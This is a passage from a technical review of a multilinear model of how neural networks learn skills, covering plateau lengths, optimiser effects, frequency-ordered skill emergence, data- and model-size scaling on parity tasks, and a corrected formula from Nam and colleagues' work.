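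This second case can arise in networks that must find their own features, but not in the multilinear model, where each skill's function is fixed in advance and two numbers set only its strength. In experiments with nonlinear networks, Kunin and colleagues found that choosing starting weights to make the earlier layers learn faster could speed up feature learning. These starting weights also shortened the time to grokking on modular arithmetic.

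### Plateaus in deep nonlinear networks

The layers of a deep nonlinear network can also start at different sizes. Rawal and DeWeese show that the length of the first plateau then depends on how many layers start small. If $r$ layers start at a small size $\varepsilon$ and the others at an ordinary size, the time to leave the saddle follows the same laws as for a product of $r$ factors: it is roughly constant for $r = 1$, grows as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r = 2$, and grows as $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r \geq 3$. The total number of layers does not affect the exponent.

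Because the activation functions are almost linear near the saddle, each small layer grows at a rate set by the product of the others. In a linear network, the differences between the layers' squared sizes would be constant. Here they drift, but so slowly near zero that the small layers remain comparable in size until the network escapes. The escape time is also inversely proportional to the strength of the linear correlation between inputs and correct outputs, which corresponds to $pS$.

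For four small layers, the predicted time is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2} - \vartheta^{-2}$, where $\vartheta$ is the layer size that counts as escape. Rawal and DeWeese tested this at five starting sizes. Expressed as a percentage of the time from the smallest start, their results for tanh networks were:

| Starting size as a share of $\vartheta$ | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
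| 0.12 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.18 | 43.6% | 43.8% |
| 0.27 | 18.6% | 18.8% |
| 0.40 | 7.7% | 7.9% |
| 0.60 | 2.6% | 2.8% |

The prediction is within about 1% for the three smallest starting sizes and almost 10% too low for the largest, as expected of a theory for small starting weights. Two other activation functions, GELU and SiLU, gave nearly identical results. In a separate test, Rawal and DeWeese varied the inputs and targets across 18 conditions and used 17 at a time to predict the escape time in the remaining one, with an average error of 0.81%.

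The theory predicts relative plateau times, but the overall constant must be measured. On real images, one MNIST measurement for each value of $r$ was enough to predict the other escape times, including those on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

The theory covers only the first escape, and only networks with a single output. Even if the target has several components, the parts of them that a linear function could capture emerge together during this escape, in fixed proportions, rather than in stages. What happens afterwards is an open question.

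### Finite steps and minibatch noise

Finite steps, if small, are the least important of several differences between ordinary training and gradient flow. During the plateau, a gradient descent step multiplies each of two equal factors by $1 + \eta pS$, while gradient flow multiplies it by $e^{\eta pS}$ over the same time. This makes the plateau under gradient descent about 0.25% longer at $\eta pS = 0.005$ and about 23% longer at $\eta pS = 0.5$.

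Finite steps also shrink the difference $a^2 - b^2$, which is conserved in continuous time. Each step multiplies it by $1 - \eta^2p^2(S-R)^2$, so the factors slowly become more balanced. In the example with $\eta p = 0.005$, the difference shrinks by less than 2% in 691 steps.

Random minibatches add very little noise to the multilinear model. Every example of a skill gives the same gradient for that skill's parameters, so the only randomness is in the number of those examples in each batch. The rarest of the five parity skills has about 180 examples in a batch of 4,000. That number varies by about 7% from batch to batch, but its average over 100 batches varies by less than 1%.

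The noise also can't move a skill away from a start at exactly $a = b = 0$, because the gradient there is zero for every example. In other networks, noise can push parameters away from a saddle, but Rawal and DeWeese found that their predictions for the first plateau on real images held for both full-batch gradient descent and minibatch training.

### How Adam can shorten the plateau

The Adam optimiser can change the plateau much more. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so even a tiny gradient produces a step of nearly full length if it always points the same way.

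An idealised version moves every parameter by a fixed amount $\eta_s$ in the direction that lowers the loss, using only the sign of the gradient. For $L$ equal positive factors, skill strength before it reaches the target is then

$$R(t) = (w + \eta_s t)^L, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{(S/2)^{1/L} - w}{\eta_s}.$$

As $w$ shrinks towards zero, the time to half strength approaches a fixed limit rather than growing without bound as it does under gradient flow. With four factors, $S = 1$ and $\eta_s = 0.001$, reducing $w$ from 0.1 to 0.01 lengthens the time from 741 steps to 831. Under gradient flow with $\eta p = 0.005$, the same change lengthens it from about 10,000 steps to about 1,000,000.

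The curve still starts slowly, because a product of four small numbers is small. From $w = 0.01$, skill strength takes 552 of the 831 steps to reach 10% of its target. The sign update shortens the plateau by removing the feedback that makes small factors grow slowly, but the model remains multiplicative.

Experiments are consistent with this. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) reports that gradient descent with a small learning rate was slow to leave the neighbourhood of the saddle in deep diagonal linear networks, which use a separate product of weights for each input, and that it was slower in deeper networks. In fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, Adam ended with fewer and weaker directions of downward curvature than stochastic gradient descent, which suggests that it escaped saddle regions more effectively.

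In the idealised update, skill frequency has no effect on learning time either, because a rare skill's small gradient has the same sign as a common skill's large one. With actual Adam, learning time still depends somewhat on frequency. If a skill appears in a fraction $q$ of the batches, with gradient $G$ each time, its average gradient is $qG$ and its root-mean-square gradient is $\sqrt{q}\,G$. The average step is about $\sqrt{q}$ of full length, so a skill that appears in a hundredth as many batches takes about ten times as long to learn. With plain gradient descent it would take a hundred times as long. When skills share weights, the common skills probably also dominate the estimate of typical gradient size, which would slow the rare ones further.

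## When each skill emerges during training

In the multilinear model with many skills, the strength of each skill follows the logistic curve derived earlier, with its own frequency $p_k$ in place of $p$. If training data are unlimited and every skill starts at the same small strength $R(0)$, the curves differ only in $p_k$, which appears in the formula only multiplying the time $t$.

### One curve for every skill

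A skill that is ten times rarer than another has the same strength at step 10,000 as the more common one had at step 1,000. On an ordinary time axis, the rare skill's curve is the common skill's curve stretched tenfold, so it has a longer plateau and a slower takeoff. On a logarithmic axis, multiplying time by ten shifts the curve sideways, so all the skills' curves have the same shape, with those of rarer skills further to the right.

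Skill $k$ takes time proportional to $k^{\alpha+1}$ to reach a given fraction of the target scale, because $p_k$ is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. For $\alpha = 0.6$, the times for the first five skills are in the ratio 1, 3.0, 5.8, 9.2 and 13.1. These ratios don't depend on the fraction chosen, the learning rate, the target scale or the starting strength. The same timing rule is an assumption of the quantization hypothesis.

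The additive model shows the same shift. Its strength, $S(1 - e^{-\eta p_k t})$, also depends only on frequency multiplied by time, so its skills have the same relative timing. The product form determines the shape of the shared curve, in particular its plateau. Language models may behave similarly. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds that the learning curves of individual tokens have similar shapes once they are grouped by learning time.

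### When one skill finishes before the next begins

Nam and colleagues define two intervals for each skill, using a small threshold $\epsilon$. The emergence time is how long the skill takes to reach a fraction $\epsilon$ of the target scale, and the saturation time is how long it then takes to go from $\epsilon$ to $1 - \epsilon$. The logistic formula gives

$$\tau^{\text{em}}_k = \frac{1}{2\eta p_k S}\,\ln\frac{S/R(0) - 1}{1/\epsilon - 1}, \qquad \tau^{\text{sat}}_k = \frac{1}{\eta p_k S}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon} - 1\right).$$

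Learning is stage-like at skill $k$ if the skill saturates before the next one emerges:

$$\tau^{\text{sat}}_k < \tau^{\text{em}}_{k+1} - \tau^{\text{em}}_k.$$

Nam and colleagues illustrate this with $\epsilon = 0.05$, so that a skill must pass 95% of its target before the next reaches 5%.

The condition is easier to read as a comparison of ratios. Moving $\tau^{\text{em}}_k$ to the left and dividing by it gives

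$$\frac{\ln(S/R(0) - 1) + \ln 19}{\ln(S/R(0) - 1) - \ln 19} < \left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)^{\alpha+1}.$$

The left side is the time a skill takes to reach 95% divided by the time it takes to reach 5%. This ratio is the same for every skill and measures the width of the rise on a logarithmic axis. The right side measures the spacing between neighbouring skills on that axis, also as a ratio. It shrinks towards 1 as $k$ grows, so neighbouring curves eventually overlap, however narrow the rise.

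With $R(0)/S = 10^{-6}$, the rise has a width of 1.54. For $\alpha = 0.6$, the gaps between the first five skills are 3.03, 1.91, 1.58 and 1.43, in order, so only the first three skills finish before the next one begins. The next table gives the largest starting strength at each rank for which a skill would finish before the next one begins.

| Skill | Time ratio to the next skill | Largest $R(0)/S$ for stage-like learning |
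|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.03 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 0.00008 |
| 3 | 1.58 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 4 | 1.43 | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 10 | 1.16 | $2 \times 10^{-17}$ |
| 100 | 1.016 | $2 \times 10^{-161}$ |

The last value is about $e^{-370}$, so each of the two parameters would have to start near $10^{-80}$, far below the smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can store. Reducing the starting strength from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ only raises the number of stage-like skills from three to six.

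Nam and colleagues write that a sufficiently small initialization produces stage-like learning. This is true for any fixed list of skills, but the required initialization shrinks exponentially as the list grows. Gissin and colleagues identified the same obstacle for products of two factors, though theirs depends on a ratio of targets rather than a ratio of frequencies.

### Why the order survives when stages overlap

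In the multilinear model, more frequent skills emerge first, even when their learning overlaps with that of other skills. Each skill's strength is the same increasing function of $p_k t$, so at any moment a more frequent skill is stronger than a less frequent one. The skills also have separate parameters, so the formula for emergence time holds whether or not the previous skill has finished emerging.

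The order depends on the skills starting at similar strengths. Suppose skill 4 starts at a millionth of its target. Skill 5 would reach half strength first only if it started more than about 63 times higher, but skill 101 would overtake skill 100 if it started only about 25% higher. The model's predictions are therefore much more reliable for skills far apart in frequency than for neighbouring skills far down the list.

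Experiments with more skills show an imperfect ordering. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* reports a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time for 64 parity tasks of two bits each, where −1 would mean that the network learned them strictly from most to least frequent. Swaps between tasks next to each other in frequency would weaken the correlation, but differences in task difficulty could too.

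The same work models learning time as difficulty divided by frequency. Difficulty depends on what the network has already learned, so frequency alone sets the order only among equally difficult skills. In a test, some tasks ("children") used the answers to others ("parents"). When child tasks came up 1.1 times as often as parent tasks, the network learned the parents first. When they came up five times as often, it learned most of the children first, apparently without building on the parents. The multilinear model can't represent this behavior because learning one skill never makes another easier in that model.

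### How the separate curves add up to a smooth loss

Since skill loss also depends only on $p_k t$, it can be written as $\ell(p_k t)$. With a long list of skills, an integral approximates the total loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(t) \approx \int_1^\infty A k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,\ell\big(A k^{-(\alpha+1)}t\big)\,dk.$$

Substituting $k = u\,t^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ removes the time dependence from $\ell$. Once the most frequent skills have saturated, the loss falls as $t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, the same power law as under the quantization hypothesis. For $\alpha = 0.6$ the exponent is −0.375, so doubling the training time reduces the loss by about 23%.

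This calculation doesn't require stage-like learning. Nam and colleagues also give a more intuitive derivation that does, but it assumes a large $k$, where the condition for stage-like learning is hardest to meet. The result doesn't depend on stage-like learning because the exact shape of $\ell$ affects only the constant in front of the power law. This is also why the additive model has the same exponent. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) likewise attributes smooth power laws to many abrupt learning curves on different timescales.

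When the list of skills is finite, the loss can deviate from the power law, especially when $\alpha$ is small. Nam and colleagues found a visible deviation in a simulation with 50,000 skills and $\alpha = 0.1$. If the list were unlimited, skills beyond the 50,000th would make up about a third of all examples, so leaving them out changes the loss substantially. Correcting for the missing skills brought the prediction much closer to the simulation.

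### The test on a two-layer network

Nam and colleagues tested the predicted curves on an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units. They trained it on the five-skill parity task ($\alpha = 0.6$, $S = 5$) by stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.05, using 4,000 new examples at each of 30,000 steps. They measured each skill's strength every 50 steps and repeated the experiment at least ten times.

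To allow for the extra time the network needs to construct the parity functions, Nam and colleagues multiplied each built-in function by a constant $B$ between 0 and 1, and wrote the resulting curve as

$$\frac{R_k(t)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{S}{R(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta p_k B^2 S t}}.$$

They chose the constant by training a separate network on a single skill, whose curve $B^2 = 1/22$ fitted well. They then used the same value for all five skills. (Solving gradient flow for the modified model actually gives $B$ in the exponent rather than $B^2$. This doesn't affect the predictions, because the fit determines the overall slowdown, which is a factor of 22 under either name.)

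If skill strength starts at a millionth of the target, the original model would reach half strength on the first skill at about step 47 and on the fifth at about step 610. With the slowdown, these times become about 1,030 and 13,500 steps.

The calibrated model predicted when all five skills would emerge in the network. The calibrated constant slows every skill equally, so the spacing between them comes from the skill frequencies alone. The predicted spacing matches the network's, and this match is the most informative part of the result because it suggests that a skill's delay is close to inversely proportional to its frequency. It also suggests that the five skills interfere little with one another, even though they share hidden units.

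The value 1/22 is less informative. A lower starting strength and a slower learning rate both delay emergence, so the fitted slowdown depends on the starting strength assumed in the model. The network's initial strength is also somewhat uncertain, because Nam and colleagues give the standard deviation of its initial weights as 0.001 in their description of the methods and 0.01 in their table of settings. In a product of two factors, shrinking both tenfold reduces the starting strength a hundredfold. From a start of one millionth, that would lengthen the time to half strength by a third.

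Nam and colleagues suggest that the network behaves as if its skills were separate because it learns them at different times, and Nam, Lee and colleagues repeat this explanation in their 2025 position paper. Five skills are a favourable case for it, since the ratios between neighbouring skills' emergence times are largest at the top of the list. The fiftieth and fifty-first skills would emerge only about 3% apart, so their takeoffs would overlap almost entirely. The experiment doesn't show whether the network would still learn them independently.

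### Why the network finishes more slowly

The network's skills began to emerge at about the times the calibrated model predicted, but they took longer than predicted to reach full strength. Nam and colleagues attribute this delay to how a network builds a parity function from several hidden units. Each unit's contribution to the skill strength follows its own roughly S-shaped curve, and the slowest units stretch out the end of the combined curve.

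They demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units that learns the parity of three bits from all eight possible inputs. To keep the equations short, they tie the weights together so that only four adjustable numbers remain: one for each unit, here called $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, and a constant $c$. The network's output depends on the bits only through $s = x_1 - x_2 + x_3$, which is even exactly when the number of ones is even:

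$$f = -2u_1^2\,[-s]_+ + u_2^2\,[1-s]_+ + u_3^2\,[s-1]_+ + c.$$

Here $[z]_+$ is the ReLU function. The output is correct for every input when $u_1^2 = u_2^2 = u_3^2 = 2S$ and $c = -S$.

| $s$ | Inputs | Active units | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 010 | 1 and 2 | $-S$ |
| 0 | 000, 011, 110 | 2 | $+S$ |
| 1 | 001, 100, 111 | none | $-S$ |
| 2 | 101 | 3 | $+S$ |

Each $u^2$ is a product of an incoming and an outgoing weight, so each unit has the feedback that produces an S-shaped curve. But the units receive different gradients because they respond to different inputs. Unit 2 is active on four of the eight inputs, while units 1 and 3 are active on one each. Unit 1 compensates with an outgoing weight twice as large, but unit 3 does not.

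In the simulation, units 1 and 2 saturated at similar times and unit 3 took about twice as long. In the finished network, unit 1 supplies half of the skill strength and units 2 and 3 supply a quarter each, so a substantial part of the skill arrives late. A single logistic curve, which Nam and colleagues drew with $B^2 = 1/3$, doesn't reproduce this late growth. The wide network in the main experiment has many more units that can learn at different speeds. A better fit would need a sum of several logistic curves, with more constants to estimate.

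### The transformer test

Nam and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on five parity skills. It had one block with four attention heads. They set $\alpha$ to 0.9 and $S$ to 1, used gradient descent with momentum, and started from PyTorch's default random weights. For each skill, they recorded when its strength first reached 5% of the target and averaged the results over five runs.

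The model predicts that these emergence times are proportional to $k^{1.9}$, in the ratio 1, 3.7, 8.1, 13.9 and 21.3. The measured times followed this power law. The skills also rose along S-shaped curves, but Nam and colleagues did not fit the model's full curve to them, although they had done so for the two-layer network.

This result is evidence that learning time is also inversely proportional to frequency in a second kind of network. It is weaker evidence for the product, because the additive model predicts the same ratios. The evidence for the product comes from the plateaus and S-shaped rises, which the additive model does not produce.

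### How the optimiser changes the timing

Both timing experiments used forms of plain gradient descent. Adam weakens the effect of frequency, as the previous section explained, and it can also delay one skill until another has been learned. *Physics of Skill Learning* describes a two-layer network trained with Adam on two independent parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and performance on it began to improve rapidly only after the network had learned the common one.

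To explain this, the same work uses a simpler model in which each skill's strength is the distance travelled along its own direction in parameter space. With plain gradient descent, the time to learn the rarer of two skills was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. With the sign-only update, the rarer skill took about twice as long as the common one, no matter how rare it was. Adam fell between these two methods.

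The skills' directions are at right angles, but each direction involves nearly all the parameters, so both skills' gradients affect the sign of each update. The common skill has the larger gradient, which determines almost every sign until that skill is nearly learned. That gradient then shrinks, and the rarer skill's gradient determines the signs instead.

This simpler model has no product of parameters and no small starting strength, yet it can learn skills one after another. Stage-like learning in a network trained with Adam is therefore not enough to show that a product model describes the network.

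## When each skill emerges as the dataset grows

In the timing experiments, new examples arrived at every step, so the networks always had enough data. To study dataset size, Nam and colleagues trained networks on fixed datasets of different sizes and measured the skill strengths at the end of training. The strength of skill $k$ then depends on $d_k$, the number of examples in the dataset that exercise it.

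### Why the multilinear model needs only one example

For a fixed dataset of $D$ examples, of which $d_k$ involve skill $k$, the logistic curve contains $d_k/D$ in place of $p_k$. If $d_k$ is zero, the skill's parameters receive no gradient and its strength stays at its tiny starting value. If $d_k$ is one or more, the strength eventually reaches the target scale $S$, but takes longer when there are fewer examples. With $S = 5$ and a learning rate of 0.05, a skill with one example among 10,000 would take about 276,000 steps to grow from a millionth of its target strength to half of it.

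One example is enough because the model already contains the skill's function and only has to learn how large to make it, which a single correct answer of $+5$ or $-5$ determines.

A random dataset includes skill $k$ with probability $1 - (1 - p_k)^D$. If the starting strengths are negligible, the expected loss after full training is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \frac{S^2}{2}\sum_k p_k\,(1 - p_k)^D.$$

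For a long list of skills, this falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, the same exponent as for training time. Nam and colleagues prove this scaling assuming that the number of training steps grows slightly faster than $D$, so that even a skill with one example has time to develop.

An ordinary network has to learn which three of the 32 skill bits matter. There are 4,960 possible triples, and each example rules out only about half of the remaining wrong ones, because the others match the answer by chance. A program that checked every triple would usually find the right one after about 20 examples, but networks trained by gradient descent need many more.

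### Splitting a skill into pieces

To make the multilinear model need more than one example, Nam and colleagues divided each skill function into $D_c$ pieces, $e_{k,1}, \dots, e_{k,D_c}$, each with its own trainable weight:

$$f = \sum_k a_k \sum_{l=1}^{D_c} B_{k,l}\,e_{k,l}, \qquad g_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D_c}}\sum_{l=1}^{D_c} e_{k,l}.$$

Each piece is zero on examples of other skills, so the model still learns each skill independently. On examples of its own skill, the square of a piece averages 1, and the product of two different pieces averages zero. Nam and colleagues don't specify the pieces any further.

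The model's output on skill $k$ depends on the combined weights $c_l = a_k B_{k,l}$. The skill is fully learned when every $c_l$ equals $S/\sqrt{D_c}$. Each training example supplies one linear equation for these $D_c$ unknowns. With fewer than $D_c$ examples, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and most of them are wrong on new inputs. Once there are $D_c$ independent equations, only the correct weights fit.

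Below that number, gradient descent starting from weights near zero converges to the minimum-norm fit, which is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights $c_l$. The values of the $D_c$ pieces on a training example form a vector, and every update to the weights $B_{k,l}$ is a combination of these vectors. Since the weights start near zero, they also end as such a combination, and the minimum-norm fit is the only perfect fit of this form.

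### The fit to one skill and the prediction for five

Nam and colleagues trained networks on a single skill and found that $D_c = 800$ was a good approximation. They then used this value to predict the results for five skills with $\alpha = 0.6$. They trained the networks in batches of 2,000 and halved the learning rate every 50,000 steps.

A dataset contains about $p_k D$ examples of skill $k$, so the skill should be complete at $D = 800/p_k$. For each skill, the table compares this size with the size at which the basic multilinear model would have a 95% chance of learning it.

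| Skill | Skill frequency | Dataset size for a 95% chance of one example | Dataset size for 800 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.593 | 4 | 1,350 |
| 2 | 0.196 | 14 | 4,100 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 28 | 7,800 |
| 4 | 0.064 | 45 | 12,400 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 65 | 17,700 |

Chance has little effect on the last column. A random dataset of 17,700 examples contains 800 examples of the fifth skill, give or take about 28.

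Nam and colleagues report that the calibrated model also approximated the emergence of all five skills. As with training time, the spacing between skills is more informative than the individual values, and the dataset sizes in the last column have the same ratios as the emergence times. Michaud and colleagues had similarly assumed that a network needs a certain number of examples of each skill.

### An error in the formula for skill strength

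For a skill with fewer than $D_c$ examples, Nam and colleagues give the final strength as

$$R_k = S\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{d_k}{D_c}}\right).$$

The published formula is inconsistent with the paper's own definition of skill strength, as a case with two pieces shows. Suppose the first piece equals $\sqrt{2}\,g_k$ on half of the skill's inputs and zero on the rest, and the second piece does the same with the halves swapped. These pieces meet all the conditions. After one example from the first half, the minimum-norm fit gives the first piece its correct weight and leaves the second at zero. The model's output is then exactly right on the first half of the inputs and zero on the others. Skill strength is the average of the output multiplied by the correct sign, so it is $S/2$, but the formula gives $0.29S$.

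The general calculation is short. Let $v$ be the vector whose $D_c$ entries all equal $1/\sqrt{D_c}$, so that the correct weights are $Sv$. The minimum-norm fit keeps only the part of $Sv$ that lies in the space spanned by the training examples' vectors. If $P$ is the projection onto that space, the fitted weights are $c = SPv$. The pieces are orthonormal, so averages over inputs become products of vectors:

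$$R_k = v \cdot c = S\,|Pv|^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}_X[f^2] = |c|^2 = S^2\,|Pv|^2.$$

With $d_k$ independent examples, the space has $d_k$ of the $D_c$ possible dimensions. Averaged over training sets, it captures a share $q = d_k/D_c$ of the squared length of $v$. The expected strength is therefore

$$R_k = S\,\frac{d_k}{D_c}.$$

The mistake comes from converting loss into strength. Nam and colleagues correctly find a skill loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}S^2(1 - q)$. They then set this equal to $\tfrac{1}{2}(S - R_k)^2$ and solve for $R_k$. That leaves out the second term of the skill loss, which is zero in the basic multilinear model but not here, because the minimum-norm fit also contains output unrelated to the skill:

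$$\mathcal{L}_k = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}S^2(1-q)^2}_{\text{shortfall in strength}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}S^2\,q(1-q)}_{\text{unrelated output}} = \tfrac{1}{2}S^2(1-q).$$

With half the required examples, each term is $S^2/8$. The published formula assumes the whole loss comes from the shortfall in strength, so it gives too low a strength.

The theory that Nam and colleagues cite for this step gives the same correction. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) analyses kernel regression, which fits data using a fixed set of features. Simon and colleagues define a function's learnability as its overlap with the fitted function, which is $R_k/S$ here. When all $D_c$ pieces have the same learnability, $d_k/D_c$, any normalised combination of them has that learnability too. They also prove that the test error, as a share of its initial value, is at least $(1 -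 R_k/S)^2$. The published formula treats this inequality as an equality, so it gives a lower bound on the strength.

| Examples of the skill ($D_c = 800$) | Published formula | Corrected strength |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | $0.05S$ | $0.10S$ |
| 200 | $0.13S$ | $0.25S$ |
| 400 | $0.29S$ | $0.50S$ |
| 600 | $0.50S$ | $0.75S$ |
| 720 | $0.68S$ | $0.90S$ |
| 800 | $S$ | $S$ |

### The network's sharper rise

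The correction weakens the match with the network. Nam and colleagues had already noted that the network's strength rose more abruptly than their formula predicted, especially when a skill had far fewer than 800 examples. The published curve starts slowly and then steepens, going from 10% to 90% of the target as the number of examples rises about fivefold, from 152 to 792. The corrected curve is a straight line with no slow start, and it takes a ninefold increase, from 80 to 720 examples, to cover the same range.

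The best value of $D_c$ would probably also change. The published curve reaches half strength at 600 examples, and a straight line through the same point would need $D_c = 1{,}200$. The fifth skill would then be complete at a dataset size of about 26,600 instead of 17,700. The predicted relative spacing of the skills would stay the same, because any formula that depends only on $d_k/D_c$ gives dataset sizes inversely proportional to skill frequency.

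Nam and colleagues suggest that the network's rise is sharper because its skills are not fully separate. In their model, even a few examples of a rare skill strengthen that skill. A network might instead fit those examples as noise in the more frequent skills, without learning anything general from them.

That can't be the whole explanation, since a network learning a single parity also shows an abrupt rise. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, several members of the same group (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) studied networks of 512 hidden units learning a parity of 4 bits out of 35. They report that the strength stayed at zero up to a critical dataset size, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 examples, and then jumped. In the limit of infinite width, where the network's features stay fixed, the strength rose smoothly.

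They explain the jump as a competition. Weight decay and random noise in the training keep the weights small and spread evenly over the input bits, while the data pull some units towards the relevant bits. Below the critical size, this pull is too weak to have a lasting effect. Above it, a slight alignment with the parity reinforces itself. This explanation may not apply directly to the experiments with five skills, which used no weight decay or added noise. The model with $D_c$ pieces lacks this self-reinforcement because its pieces are fixed, so each new example adds about the same amount to the skill.

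### Why an additive model gives the same result

Nam and colleagues reproduced this result with the additive model by replacing each combined weight $a_k B_{k,l}$ with a single parameter $W_{k,l}$ and keeping the same pieces. For any given dataset, the final skill strength is the same in both models.

In the product version, the gradient for the weights $B_{k,l}$ is the additive model's gradient multiplied by $a_k$. Because $a_k$ is the same for all the pieces of a skill, it changes how fast the weights move but can't move them out of the space spanned by the training examples. Both models therefore finish at the same minimum-norm fit, provided that they start near zero and that $a_k$ doesn't get stuck at zero. In that case, measurements taken at the end of training can't distinguish the two models.

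The same is true of model size, where the limit is the number of pieces the model can hold. The results for dataset size and model size are therefore not evidence for multiplication, but they suggest that skills are roughly separate and that a network needs a certain amount of each resource per skill.

### How many examples a parity should need

$D_c$ is fitted, but research on sparse parity gives some idea of its value. The table shows how the required number of examples grows for a parity of $k$ bits out of $n$. The last column omits constants and logarithmic factors, except in the first row, which repeats the earlier estimate of 20.

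| Method | Growth in examples needed | Value for $n = 32$, $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every combination of bits | $k \log n$ | 20 |
| Sign-based gradient descent, 2024 guarantee | $n^{k-1}$ | 1,024 |
| Any fixed kernel, minimum | $n^k$ | 32,768 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, 2022 guarantee | $n^{k+1}$ | 1,048,576 |

The large gap between the first two rows arises because gradient descent averages gradients over examples. Near the start of training, the average gradients of relevant and irrelevant weights differ by only about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$ (here 1/32) of the typical gradient on one example. Averaging over $m$ examples leaves a random error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ on the same scale, so $m$ must be around 1,000 before the difference stands out.

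Algorithms that solve equations avoid this problem. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for systems of linear equations, learns parities quickly if every answer is correct. Computer scientists believe that if even a small share of the answers are wrong, any method needs a number of steps that grows as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$.

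The 1,024 comes from *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024). They prove that a two-layer network can learn the parity from about $n^{k-1}$ examples when each update uses mainly the sign of the gradient. This matches the known minimum for methods that rely on noisy averages, up to logarithmic factors. The earlier guarantee in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* required $n^{k+1}$ examples.

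A fitted value of 800 is therefore about the right size, but its closeness to 1,024 may be a coincidence. Kou and colleagues' result describes how the requirement grows with $n$, and the omitted constants could be large. They also train only the first layer of a network with a special activation function and use each example once, whereas Nam and colleagues trained an ordinary ReLU network repeatedly on the same examples.

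Simon and colleagues prove that in kernel regression, where the features are fixed, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to at most the number of training examples. A kernel that treats all 32 bits alike gives each of the 4,960 triples the same average learnability, which with 800 examples can't exceed 800/4,960, or 16% of full strength. The network was close to full strength with about 800 examples, so its features must have changed during training. The model with $D_c$ pieces also succeeds with 800 examples, even though its features are fixed, but only because Nam and colleagues chose pieces that add up to the right parity.

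The figure of 800 also depends on the network as well as the task. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, trained two-layer networks on fixed sets of parity examples and found that wider networks succeeded with fewer examples. They attribute this to luck, because a wider network is more likely to have a unit whose starting weights happen to pick out the relevant bits easily. Starting each unit with only a few non-zero weights also reduced the number of examples needed. A network much narrower than 1,000 units would probably have given a larger $D_c$.

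Once a dataset is large enough, making it larger can slow training down. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied a parity of 6 bits out of 20, using the whole dataset for each update. Training on 16,384 examples took about 1,500 steps, while training on all 1,048,576 possible inputs took more than 2,000. They trace the speedup to chance imbalances in small datasets, which make the second layer's weights grow sooner and so speed up learning in the first layer. Training on a small dataset with random answers gave a similar speedup. The multilinear model doesn't show this effect, because taking a random subset of the data barely changes each skill's share $d_k/D$, which sets how fast the skill is learned.

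## When each skill emerges as the model grows

In the basic multilinear model, size is a question of which skill functions the model contains. A model of size $N$ has $N$ pairs of parameters, one for each of the $N$ most frequent skills. With unlimited data and training time, all of those skills reach the target scale $S$. Every rarer skill stays at zero, because the model has no function for it. The remaining loss depends only on how often the missing skills come up:

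$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{S^2}{2}\sum_{k>N} p_k.$$

When there are many skills, the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. With $\alpha = 0.6$, doubling $N$ reduces the loss by about 34%.

### Splitting a skill among several units

An ordinary two-layer network can't compute a parity with a single hidden unit. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues split each skill function into $N_c$ pieces, as they did for dataset size. $N$ now counts pieces instead of whole skills, and each piece stands for one hidden unit. They list the pieces skill by skill, from the most frequent skill to the least, and a model of size $N$ contains the first $N$ pieces.

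At most one skill is then incomplete. Call it skill $q$, and let $r$ be the number of its pieces that the model contains:

$$q = \left\lfloor\frac{N-1}{N_c}\right\rfloor + 1, \qquad r = N - (q-1)N_c.$$

After full training, the skill strengths are

$$R_k = \begin{cases} S & k < q \\ S\,r/N_c & k = q \\ 0 & k > q. \end{cases}$$

The middle line holds because the pieces are uncorrelated. With unlimited data, the weight of each piece settles at $S/\sqrt{N_c}$ whether or not the others are present. Each piece has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{N_c}$ with the skill's function, so it adds $S/N_c$ to the skill strength. This formula agrees with the definition of skill strength, unlike the published formula for dataset size.

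### The experiment on hidden width

Nam and colleagues trained their two-layer network on the five-skill parity task with $\alpha = 0.6$, varying the width of the hidden layer. They gave the network plenty of training time and data, and measured the skill strengths at the end of training. They repeated this experiment 50 times, compared with ten for the experiments on training time and data.

They also replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, because a network with too few units can get stuck near saddle points and Adam is more likely to escape them. Nam and colleagues argue that any optimiser is suitable if it preserves the order in which the network learns the skills, and they expect Adam and plain gradient descent to reach the same solution with unlimited data. Neither point is certain, because Adam weakens the effect of skill frequency on learning time, and narrow networks can reach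 different solutions even with the same optimiser.

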